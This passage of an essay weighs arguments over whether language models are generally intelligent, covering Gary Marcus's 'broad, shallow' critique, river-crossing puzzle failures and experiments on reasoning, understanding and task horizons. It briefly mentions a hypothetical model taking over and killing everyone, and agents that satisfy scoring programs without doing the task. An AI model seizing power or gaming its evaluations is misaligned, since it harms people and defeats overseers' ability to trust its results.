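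He also brings up the giant look-up table, which could give all the right answers without being intelligent. Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, so no real machine could succeed by using one. Maudlin replies that language models show an unintelligent system needn't be so large, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His argument about imitation fruit is a reason to test the models more carefully, with tasks that imitation wouldn't solve, but we can't infer from it how they will do.

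Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, argue that the claim that AGI has arrived depends on a weakened definition of AGI. They also offer evidence that people and language models can behave similarly despite underlying differences. In an experiment by Loru, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2025), people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models usually gave a confident rating, even when told that the matter was uncertain.

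This is a good reply to one argument from Chen and colleagues, who defend models that make things up by pointing out that people also have false memories and biases, often with great confidence. People do, but their confidence is still some guide to whether they are right. A philosophy professor, to use an example from the Daily Nous discussion, can tell a student roughly where her own knowledge ends. If a model can't, its errors are harder to work around, even if it makes no more of them than she does. However, the experiment tested models from 2025 or earlier, and better calibration would not require a new kind of system.

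Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Even if the estimate is right, it measures how companies use AI, and DeepMind's fourth principle is a good reason to separate use from capability. They also play down the models' solutions to open mathematical problems, partly on the grounds that some problems stay open only because they are obscure. By the end of 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so obscurity can no longer explain their success.

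### What a person can still learn

Chen and colleagues are right that generality can't require perfection or universal mastery. But people's generality may lie in their ability to learn rather than in what they have already mastered. The cardiologist who can't read music could take lessons. Goertzel and the other founders of AGI research meant this ability when they spoke of generality, and a person can have it without being an expert at anything. So one can accept Chen and colleagues' point and still ask whether a model can learn what it doesn't yet know.

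Daily Nous quotes their answer that learning slowly doesn't make the result worse. A chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who needed only one. This is correct about chess, but both players have finished learning, and the objection is about how they would cope with an unfamiliar game.

In-context learning is the obvious candidate for such an ability in language models, which is why Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave instructability so much weight. A model can read a page of rules for an invented game and play at once, which few people could do as quickly. But its connection strengths normally stay fixed after release, so it won't remember the rules in the next conversation unless the harness stores notes. A music student, by contrast, keeps what she learned last week and builds on it. It is an empirical question whether stored notes can support the same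 progress over months of practice, and passing an olympiad or a doctoral exam doesn't show that they can.

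## The argument that language models are broad but shallow, 2025

Gary Marcus agrees that language models will attempt almost anything, but he doesn't think this makes them generally intelligent. He calls what they have "broad, shallow intelligence". He proposed the name in early 2025, probably in January. His post mentions OpenAI's model o3, announced in December 2024, and an article he wrote the week before about people redefining AGI. That article was most likely *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, in which he expects more redefinitions in 2025.

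### Three founders and a missing category

The post began with a remark by Chollet that we will have AGI once it is no longer easy to think of problems that ordinary people can solve without training and AI models can't. Such problems were still easy to find, he wrote, so AGI had not arrived. Legg replied that he had used the same criterion inside DeepMind for at least ten years, though only for cognitive problems, and that AI might meet it in the coming years. After Marcus shared this, Goertzel added that, for the founders, AGI had required humanlike generalisation and not just broad knowledge and skills. He said that no system he had seen built around a language model came "remotely close" to this.

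Chollet and Goertzel agreed that AGI had not arrived, but they set different criteria for it. Under Chollet's, a model fails if there is one large family of easy problems it can't solve, however many hard ones it can. This criterion has no fixed list of tasks, so developers can't train a model for it, but people can also disagree about whether failures are still "easy" to find. Goertzel asks for depth in the form of transfer, so a model with no easy failures left might still fall short of his criterion because it learns poorly from experience.

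Marcus writes that nobody serious thinks AGI is already here. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said in 2023 that it was, but Marcus thinks such claims depend on weakening the term's definition.

Marcus still needed a word for existing language models. In their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, he and Ernest Davis had contrasted narrow systems such as AlphaGo with a general AI that could handle any reasonable request. They wrote the book in 2018, just before language models became widespread. Language models aren't narrow, but by Marcus's standard they aren't general either.

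### Marcus's definition of 2022

That standard is a definition he wrote after consulting Goertzel and Legg. It requires an AGI to be flexible and general, with "resourcefulness and reliability" comparable to or better than that of people. He published it on May 31, 2022, in an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Legg, Goertzel and Peter Voss, who all helped coin the term "AGI", approved of the definition.

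Musk had just said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and, with Davis, named five things that he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
- Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
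- Convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the tasks. In 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system had to do them, since three separate systems would not be general. Musk had not answered a week later. Marcus has since made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI.

Marcus ordered the list from what most people find easiest to what takes expertise, but AI has not progressed in that order. By late 2026, AI systems had converted some very long proofs into symbolic form, while robots had made much slower progress at cooking in unfamiliar kitchens.

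"Resourcefulness" is the vaguest word in the definition. Marcus says language models lack it because they don't check facts or whether their own answers make sense. The 2025 post is largely about understanding, which the definition doesn't mention.

### The river-crossing puzzle

The main example in the post is a river-crossing puzzle. In the classic version, which DailyAI quotes from Wikipedia, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of the three. Without him there, the wolf would eat the goat and the goat would eat the cabbage, so he takes the goat first. He can't leave the goat with whichever he takes next, so he has to bring the goat back, which is the step that people find hard.

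Abhijit Mahabal, the AI researcher whose examples Marcus uses, gave ChatGPT a trivial version of the river-crossing puzzle, with no wolf, no cabbage and no limit on the boat. A man and a goat are on one side of a river with a boat, and both want to cross, so they can cross together. Mind Matters' *A Man, A Boat, and a Goat — and a Chatbot!* (2024) prints the reply, which ends with the man taking across a cabbage that the prompt had not mentioned.

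The economist Gary Smith, who wrote the article for this advocacy institute's website, then tried three other chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot had the man leave the boat on the far bank and walk back across the river. GPT-3.5's answer is the most informative because it matches the classic solution almost crossing by crossing.

| Crossing | Classic solution | GPT-3.5, with only a man and a goat |
|---|---|---|
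| 1 | Takes the goat over | Takes the goat over |
| 2 | Returns alone | Returns alone |
| 3 | Takes the wolf over | Crosses alone |
| 4 | Brings the goat back | Brings the goat back |
| 5 | Takes the cabbage over | Crosses alone |
| 6 | Returns alone | Returns alone, "to reunite with the goat" |
| 7 | Takes the goat over | (missing) |

The model's answer leaves the man and the goat on the bank where they started, although it also states that both successfully crossed. Bringing the goat back makes sense only if it would eat something on the far bank or be eaten there. So the answer almost certainly came from the old puzzle rather than from tracking the positions of the man, the goat and the boat. Given a suitable description of the problem, the General Problem Solver of 1957 would have done better, because a single crossing removes every difference between the starting position and the goal.

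Other variants had similar results. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* describes a farmer with two chickens and a boat with room for all of them. Models sometimes proposed five crossings instead of one. GPT-4o could solve the classic puzzle, but DailyAI points out that the puzzle's Wikipedia page was almost certainly in its training data. The easier version is therefore the better test.

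However, a model that fails on this example may still have knowledge of boats and rivers but not use it when a question closely resembles a famous one. Similarly, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah's ark. A few transcripts also can't show how often a model fails, because the people who collected them were looking for failures and a chatbot may answer differently the next time. Marcus acknowledges that particular failures come and go, but says no system has been shown to be robust across all the variations. Researchers have also tested altered problems in controlled studies, some of which Mitchell describes in The Yale Review.

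### The argument step by step

Marcus doesn't number his premises, but his argument amounts to this:

1. Language models are broad: they can attempt a great many kinds of problem.
2. They fail on simple variants of familiar problems.
3. These failures reveal a lack of understanding.
4. General intelligence requires understanding.
5. More training of the same kind will not supply it.
6. So AGI is not near.

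The first four premises imply only that present language models are not AGI. For the fifth, Marcus (2025) argues in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling" has failed to produce AGI after about half a trillion dollars of investment. Scaling means making models larger and training them on more data.

The meaning of "shallow" changes during the argument. The claim that models fail on simple variants is about both reliability, because they can usually do such problems, and transfer, because the variants differ from the training data. The next two premises are about understanding. The case against scaling again relies on evidence about reliability, such as the errors that larger models still make. Marcus also calls language models "masters of none", which is a claim about skill. That claim is weaker now, because the leading models often do expert work.

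Marcus's definition of AGI requires human reliability, so he could argue that existing language models aren't AGI because they are less reliable than people, without mentioning understanding. But later models might fail less often. To predict that they won't improve enough, he needs a cause of the failures that more training can't remove. He proposes a lack of understanding as that cause, so his prediction is only as good as the inference from simple failures to missing understanding.

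### Failures that later models fixed

One reply is that many of the failures Marcus listed soon disappeared. The blogger Scott Alexander made this case in June 2022 in *My Bet*. He describes a cycle in which a company releases an impressive AI, somebody ("usually Gary Marcus") shows that it fails at trivial tasks, and later versions do many of those tasks. Alexander tried six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in a 2020 article by Davis and Marcus on the then-current version of GPT-3. It answered four correctly and one wrongly, and one answer was questionable.

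Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. They reran 80 of their old examples. GPT-3 succeeded on 50 percent, compared with 45 percent in 2020, but it had become worse at some examples. If six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven frogs. GPT-3 got this right in 2020 but gave five as the answer in 2022.

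They were right about Alexander's sample, but their own sample of 80 prompts was too small to settle much, because chance alone can easily move the score by five percentage points. They also graded strictly and reported that the bizarre answers of 2020 had become much rarer, an improvement that their count of successes largely didn't reflect.

Marcus generally replied that correcting individual failures doesn't fix their underlying cause. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* he granted that the models kept improving and expected each new one to be more likely to answer a given question correctly, but he saw no reason to think that they had acquired "cognitive models of the world". He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed, and his disagreement with Marcus was mainly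 about what the failures meant.

Alexander did make a testable forecast, giving a 66 percent chance that before 2030 someone would release a language model that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning and might, for example, beat a ten-year-old at such questions. Mollick judges that the remaining gaps in Fable 5.2 are in taste and no longer in simple errors, which suggests that the forecast is going well.

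Marcus suspects that developers sometimes fix the examples that critics share publicly. If so, a model's success on the puzzle about the man and the goat is little evidence that it can solve one with a nun, a parrot and a canoe. This is a reason to test new variants, but it doesn't justify ignoring improvement. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a model that can't play hangman is far from AGI, but that a later model that can play it isn't necessarily AGI. This is reasonable for any one game, but if no amount of success on new and varied problems could count in a model's favour, the premise that models fail on simple variants would be impossible to refute.

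### Reliability by degrees

Another reply is that unreliability is a matter of degree. Marcus's definition requires reliability "comparable to" that of humans, and humans make mistakes. On the day OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen declared it AGI. Marcus responded in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, citing an experiment by Colin Fraser in which o3 added integers correctly about 87 percent of the time. Ordinary software gets every sum right. A failure rate of 13 percent is poor, but it is not obviously different in kind from a rate of one percent, and a person adding numbers in their head might do worse.

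Marcus's best rejoinder is that the errors occur in unusual situations. In the letter to Musk he calls this the long tail problem. Developers have a huge amount of data about everyday situations and very little about rare ones, so a system can do well on average and still fail whenever something unusual happens. His example is a Tesla that drove into a parked jet at a mostly empty airport after its owner "summoned" it by remote control.

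Suppose 99 percent of the situations a system meets are common, and it fails in one in a thousand of those. The remaining one percent are rare, and it fails in half of them. Its overall failure rate is about 0.6 percent, but over four fifths of its failures happen in rare situations. If more data halves the failure rate in common situations, the overall rate falls only to about 0.55 percent.

This explains why a high average score can mislead and why people find the errors hard to predict. It doesn't show that the failures in rare situations are permanent. Marcus himself wrote that unusual cases were not "a literally unsolvable problem", though he thought solving them would take techniques beyond deep learning (training many-layered neural networks).

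### From a wrong answer to a lack of understanding

People make foolish mistakes too, and we don't usually conclude that they understand nothing. Alexander asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT-3. She got 73 percent right and GPT-3 got 63 percent. She was only one child, but his point doesn't depend on her exact score. Five-year-olds reason worse than adults even though they have the same parts of the brain.

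Alexander also describes interviews by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria with peasants in Uzbekistan. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When he asked what colour the bears there were, the man replied that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he had not seen. Alexander takes this as evidence that people learn logical reasoning and that it grows out of simpler pattern-matching, though the man's answer may show caution more than an inability to reason. A network that matches patterns might, with enough size and training, develop a model of the world in the same way. Alexander called himself "close to 50-50" on this theory and objected mainly to Marcus's confidence that it was false.

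Marcus replies that similar behaviour can have different causes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs that contained people from those that didn't. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but few would credit them with a flexible concept of a person. Likewise, a child and a language model might give the same wrong answer for different reasons.

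It is true that the same behaviour can have different causes, but this also weakens Marcus's own inference, because we can't tell from a foolish answer alone what a system lacks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI may combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, even within one subject. An adult who brought the goat back for no reason would probably be confused about the whole situation, but we can't assume this of a system whose abilities aren't correlated as ours are.

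Marcus gives a more specific account of the failures. He calls language models "pointillistic", meaning that their answers depend heavily on the exact wording of a question and on their training data. They do well when a prompt is close enough to many earlier examples and often fail when it differs subtly. GPT-3.5's answer about the goat fits this account very well. The account would not explain the model's correct answers to questions unlike anything in its training, but critics and users cannot easily tell which questions those are.

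The defence that people also reason by analogy is weaker than it first appears. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who passed Mahabal's puzzle on to Smith, has long argued that analogy, by which he means finding the essential structure that two situations share, is the basis of thought. The two river puzzles share a river, a boat and a goat, but the classic is hard only because the farmer can't take everything at once, and in the other puzzle he can. Marcus objects to "superficial analogy", and a good analogy would have led to the right answer.

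### Whether AGI needs understanding

Some people who accept that language models lack understanding would still deny that AGI needs it. Legg and Hutter, for example, care about understanding only so far as it improves performance. Marcus himself treats it mainly as a means. He wants a system to work out a river crossing from concepts such as boats, rivers and people because he thinks its answers won't be reliable otherwise.

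In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus says that he will be satisfied only when a system meets his 2022 definition. A system as flexible, resourceful and reliable as people would therefore count as AGI by his standard, however it worked internally. He presumably thinks that no such system could exist without understanding. If so, the premise that general intelligence requires understanding is a prediction about engineering. If a machine met the definition, either it would have acquired understanding or the premise would be false.

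### More training of the same kind

Alexander thought that the case against scaling drew a general conclusion from two small models. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. He put the human brain's equivalent at a hundred trillion, but called this the "irresponsible answer" because nobody knows how to make the comparison. On these figures, a network 100,000 times smaller than the brain could reason a little, and one 1,000 times smaller could reason better. He did not see how Marcus could conclude from this that a larger network would never reach human level.

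By 2025 Marcus had more evidence for his view, and he told Leah Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’* that language models had reached "a point of diminishing returns". But developers had also changed how they trained the models. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on LessWrong, points to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and can check their work. These are still language models, but they are trained with a large amount of extra reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts.

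Whether reasoning models refute Marcus depends on what "the same kind" of training means. If it means only larger models and more text, he may be right about its limits, but those limits don't show that AGI is far off, because developers now get most of their improvement in other ways. If it means any training of a language model, it includes the training of reasoning models, and their progress since 2025 is evidence against his premise. Marcus has long recommended neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A language model that writes and runs a program to check its answer already combines them to some extent, which makes it harder to separate language models from the systems he recommends.

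The conclusion also depends on what "near" means. Even if language models could never become AGI, another method might produce it soon. In 2025 Marcus thought AGI by 2029 very unlikely, but he expected it within roughly eight to fifteen years, which many people would call near.

### Usefulness and danger without depth

Alexander's last reply was that a system might not need real intelligence to matter. He imagines that a future language model takes over the world and kills everyone. Alien archaeologists later find that its training data included Caesar and Alexander the Great, and they conclude that the model was only matching patterns. Even if they were right, the model would still have killed everyone. The story shows that people who worry about what AI could do shouldn't relax just because it may be shallow, but it doesn't show that the model was generally intelligent.

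Willison (2025) quotes Mollick's description of o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as "Jagged AGI", meaning that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable elsewhere that it often took human expertise to find out where they could help. Marcus says that Mollick's "jagged" is what he had meant by "pointillistic". Mollick and Marcus agree about much of the evidence but disagree about whether such a system should be called AGI.

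Marcus thinks that relying on shallow systems could still cause huge problems, because nobody can guarantee that they will do what we ask. He repeated this concern in December 2025, in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, complaining that models hallucinate, or make things up, even when developers tell them not to. Marcus sees the danger in people trusting a system to do more than it can, whereas Alexander sees it in how much a system can do without understanding.

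## Experiments on whether broad competence is shallow, 2023 to 2026

Controlled experiments are better evidence than a few transcripts of models answering a puzzle about a man and a goat. Researchers change one feature of a familiar task, keep the rest the same, and count the errors over many attempts. Several groups have done this since 2023, and critics of language models often cite their results as evidence of shallowness.

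Even careful experiments can give misleading results. A model may fail because the test is faulty, such as when a puzzle has no solution. It may also succeed because its training included very similar questions, which becomes more likely once researchers publish the test. Results may also be out of date, since developers have replaced most of the models in the best-known studies several times.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

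McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tried to predict language models' weaknesses from their training. They compare this to biology. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds each year and have to find them again, have better spatial memories than scrub jays, which depend less on stored seeds. Since language models learn mainly by predicting internet text, McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better at common tasks than at rare ones. They also expected models to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks such as decoding a cipher, where likelihood has nothing to do with which answer is right.

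"Embers of Autoregression" (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, though neither is harder to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made a mistake when multiplying the same number by 7/5 and adding 31.

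| GPT-4's task | Likely text or common version | Unlikely text or rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

These results fit Marcus's description of the models as "pointillistic". The sentence about the apocalypse is a fluent guess, and a person who knew how the cipher worked would be unlikely to produce it. However, McCoy and colleagues chose tasks they expected the models to do badly on, so the percentages don't measure how often GPT-4 failed in ordinary use. The researchers also considered only the first stage of training. Later reasoning models can work through a cipher letter by letter before they answer, so they have less need to guess.

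### School arithmetic with irrelevant remarks

A year later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), a group mostly from Apple, looked for the same weakness in school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they took 100 questions from the benchmark GSM8K and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Most of the models did somewhat worse than on the originals, even though anyone who knows how to solve a problem should be able to solve it with new names and numbers of similar size.

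They also made the questions longer, for example by adding a second price change and a discount to a question about the cost of a phone call. Finally, they added remarks that sound relevant but aren't. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis in total, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

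| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The drop in scores when names and numbers are changed may be partly due to chance. A score of 96 on 100 questions has a margin of error of about four points either way, so 96 hardly differs from o1-preview's 92.7. Critics raised this objection, and Mirzadeh and colleagues now concede that the drops are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

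The effect of irrelevant remarks is much too large to be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues first showed the models eight solved versions of the same question without the remark, but this helped only some of the weaker models. The test may explain part of the effect, because school questions seldom mention anything without a reason, and a child might also assume that the small kiwis matter. Testing schoolchildren on the same questions would help show how much of the effect is peculiar to language models. But some of the errors are hard to attribute to the test. When a question asked what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentioned that prices were 10 percent lower last year, o1-preview used last year's prices.

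Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training and can't reason logically. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. Adding two conditions to each problem more than halved Phi-3-mini's score but barely changed o1-preview's, so better training had nearly removed one of the weaknesses by the time the study appeared.

The templates are public, so even a perfect score from a 2026 model would be weak evidence of transfer. Unseen tasks are a better test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the benchmark's unfamiliar games with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

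### Puzzles that get longer

In June 2025 another group at Apple, including some of the same researchers, published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose size could be increased step by step without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. Each model had to list all its moves, and a program checked them one by one.

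Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. They also compared Claude and DeepSeek with versions that answered without reasoning first. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point the models also began to reason for less time, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the full method for solving the puzzle made no real difference.

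Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, which identified two faults in the test. One was in the river-crossing puzzle, where actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the test still counted the models' answers as failures.

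The other fault was the limit on the length of answers, which was 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Lawsen estimated that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens. At that rate, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks would fit within the limit, but the 8,191 moves for 13 would not. Some models stopped partway and wrote that the pattern continued. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one that worked, though he ran only a few trials.

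Shojaee and colleagues then removed the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks, and the main result held. Models still failed at river crossings with three pairs, which take 11 moves, and at towers with 8 disks, which would need only about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the token limit and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how many tokens they could use. But stopping early doesn't explain why, with 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255.

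Small random slips don't explain it well either. If a model averaged one mistake every 40 moves, it would complete the 31 moves of the 5-disk puzzle less than half the time (0.975³¹ ≈ 0.46). Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. So its error rate per move must have been higher on the larger puzzle, even though the rules were the same and each move was no harder to work out.

Familiarity with the puzzles may be part of the reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up to about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in the river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them. If this is right, the study found a failure of transfer more than a general limit on reasoning. Familiarity also weakens Lawsen's experiment, because the program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard student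 exercise that a model can reproduce from memory.

They also disagree about whether writing a program should count as solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues compare it to using software in a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands. The comparison is reasonable if the question is about understanding, but anyone who defines AGI by the work a system can do would accept a program that moves the disks.

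Later evidence counts against a fixed limit on the length of reasoning. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave models the knowledge and plans they needed and measured how accurately they carried out the steps. Models that didn't reason before answering made more mistakes after earlier ones, but Qwen3's accuracy in reasoning mode was still fairly stable at turn 100. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, reports that an internal OpenAI model solved ten open mathematical problems in August 2026. OpenAI published 249 pages of manuscripts along with proofs that a computer can check step by step. A proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, so AI systems can now produce long chains of correct reasoning, at least where they have a way to check their work.

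### Correct definitions, wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use the concepts they define. The title refers to the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, but when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

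The theory begins with how exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept is a rule f that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, and f* is the correct rule. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any human whose answers to S all match f* must have the correct rule. Keystones can be small because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For instance, someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake.

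A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in S correctly but its rule differs from f*. An exam written for people is therefore a valid test of a model's understanding only if the model misunderstands in the same ways people do. This is a good objection to treating a model's exam results as proof of human-like competence, as Chen and colleagues partly do, because a model could pass and then make mistakes that no student who passed would make.

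To measure how often models can define a concept but not use it, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When asked to produce or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed about 40 percent of the time. They were also wrong about 27 percent of the time when judging whether something was an example. Mancoridis and colleagues report this last result as 0.55 because they double the error rate so that random guessing scores 1.

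One objection is that a definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people. Most teachers have met students who can recite a definition but can't apply it. When Mancoridis and colleagues required several correct judgments as well as the definition, the models' later answers were only modestly better. The lack of human scores is a harder problem. Some questions were about whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias, and behavioural scientists decided the right answers. A person who could define the sunk cost fallacy might also disagree with them. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this with selected examples.

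They also tested whether models were consistent by having each model write an example or a non-example of a concept and later judge which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 about 2 percent, and o3-mini less than 2 percent. But DeepSeek-R1 also failed 52 percent of the editing tasks, as high a rate as any model tested, which suggests that being consistent about a concept isn't enough for a model to use it correctly.

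### Planets, ellipses and forces

Understanding, in the sense of having a working model of a subject, is easier to test when researchers know the right model. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses around the sun, which let him predict their positions but not explain their motion. Isaac Newton later explained it with his law of gravity, in which the force between two masses is proportional to their product divided by the square of the distance between them. The law also applies to problems besides orbits.

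Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that learned to predict planets' orbits would also learn Newton's law. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it on a few examples of the force on a planet and had it predict the rest. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed very few examples, but this network's predictions were poor.

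Another program searched for a formula that matched the network's predictions of the force. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was a cosine of a cosine that left out distance. When given the true positions, velocities and masses, a simple method recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the data contained enough information to find it.

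The group found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves and then tested whether they could reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they often allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real ones. The networks had learned as much about the board as they needed to predict moves.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the orbit failure to how the network received its numbers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the network had to learn from examples that interval 3,000 is next to 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some random error during training so that it would learn to recover from its own small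 mistakes.

They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use. With 100 positions, they could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from the values inside the network, but the force less accurately. With only two, the reverse was true. Newton's mechanics requires a planet's position and velocity, and two positions are enough to work out the velocity.

The first study therefore doesn't show that prediction never leads a network to the underlying law. The network with the longer memory had also learned a real model of its subject, though it was Kepler's. This model predicted positions better because random errors affected it less. Whether it counts as shallow depends on what the network is for. Kepler's ellipses are good for predicting where Mars will be next year, but they don't help with the path of a cannonball.

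The newer result calls for some caution because Liu and colleagues simulated only suns of the same mass, so the force depended only on distance, whereas the suns in the earlier study had different masses. Finding a quantity inside a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it, which is why Vafa and colleagues tested how their network behaved on a new task. A network could pass one kind of test and fail the other.

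Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor. However, the prompt labelled the forces only as "outcomes", so a physics student might not have recognised them either. The models may have learned Newton's law but failed to recognise that it applied, which is a weakness, but a different one from not having learned the law.

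### How long a task a model can complete

The best-known measurements of reliability come from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured the length of a task by how long it takes people, and defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. They estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for o3 and similar models, and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

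METR hires professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts the task about six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the task lengths at which it crosses 50 percent and 80 percent. Reviewers also check for runs in which an agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the task.

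The hours in this result describe how difficult a task is, though people often misread them as the time for which an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR expects horizons for paid work in general to vary enormously. The human professionals are new to the project, so a two-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time. Estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because METR has too few tasks of that length.

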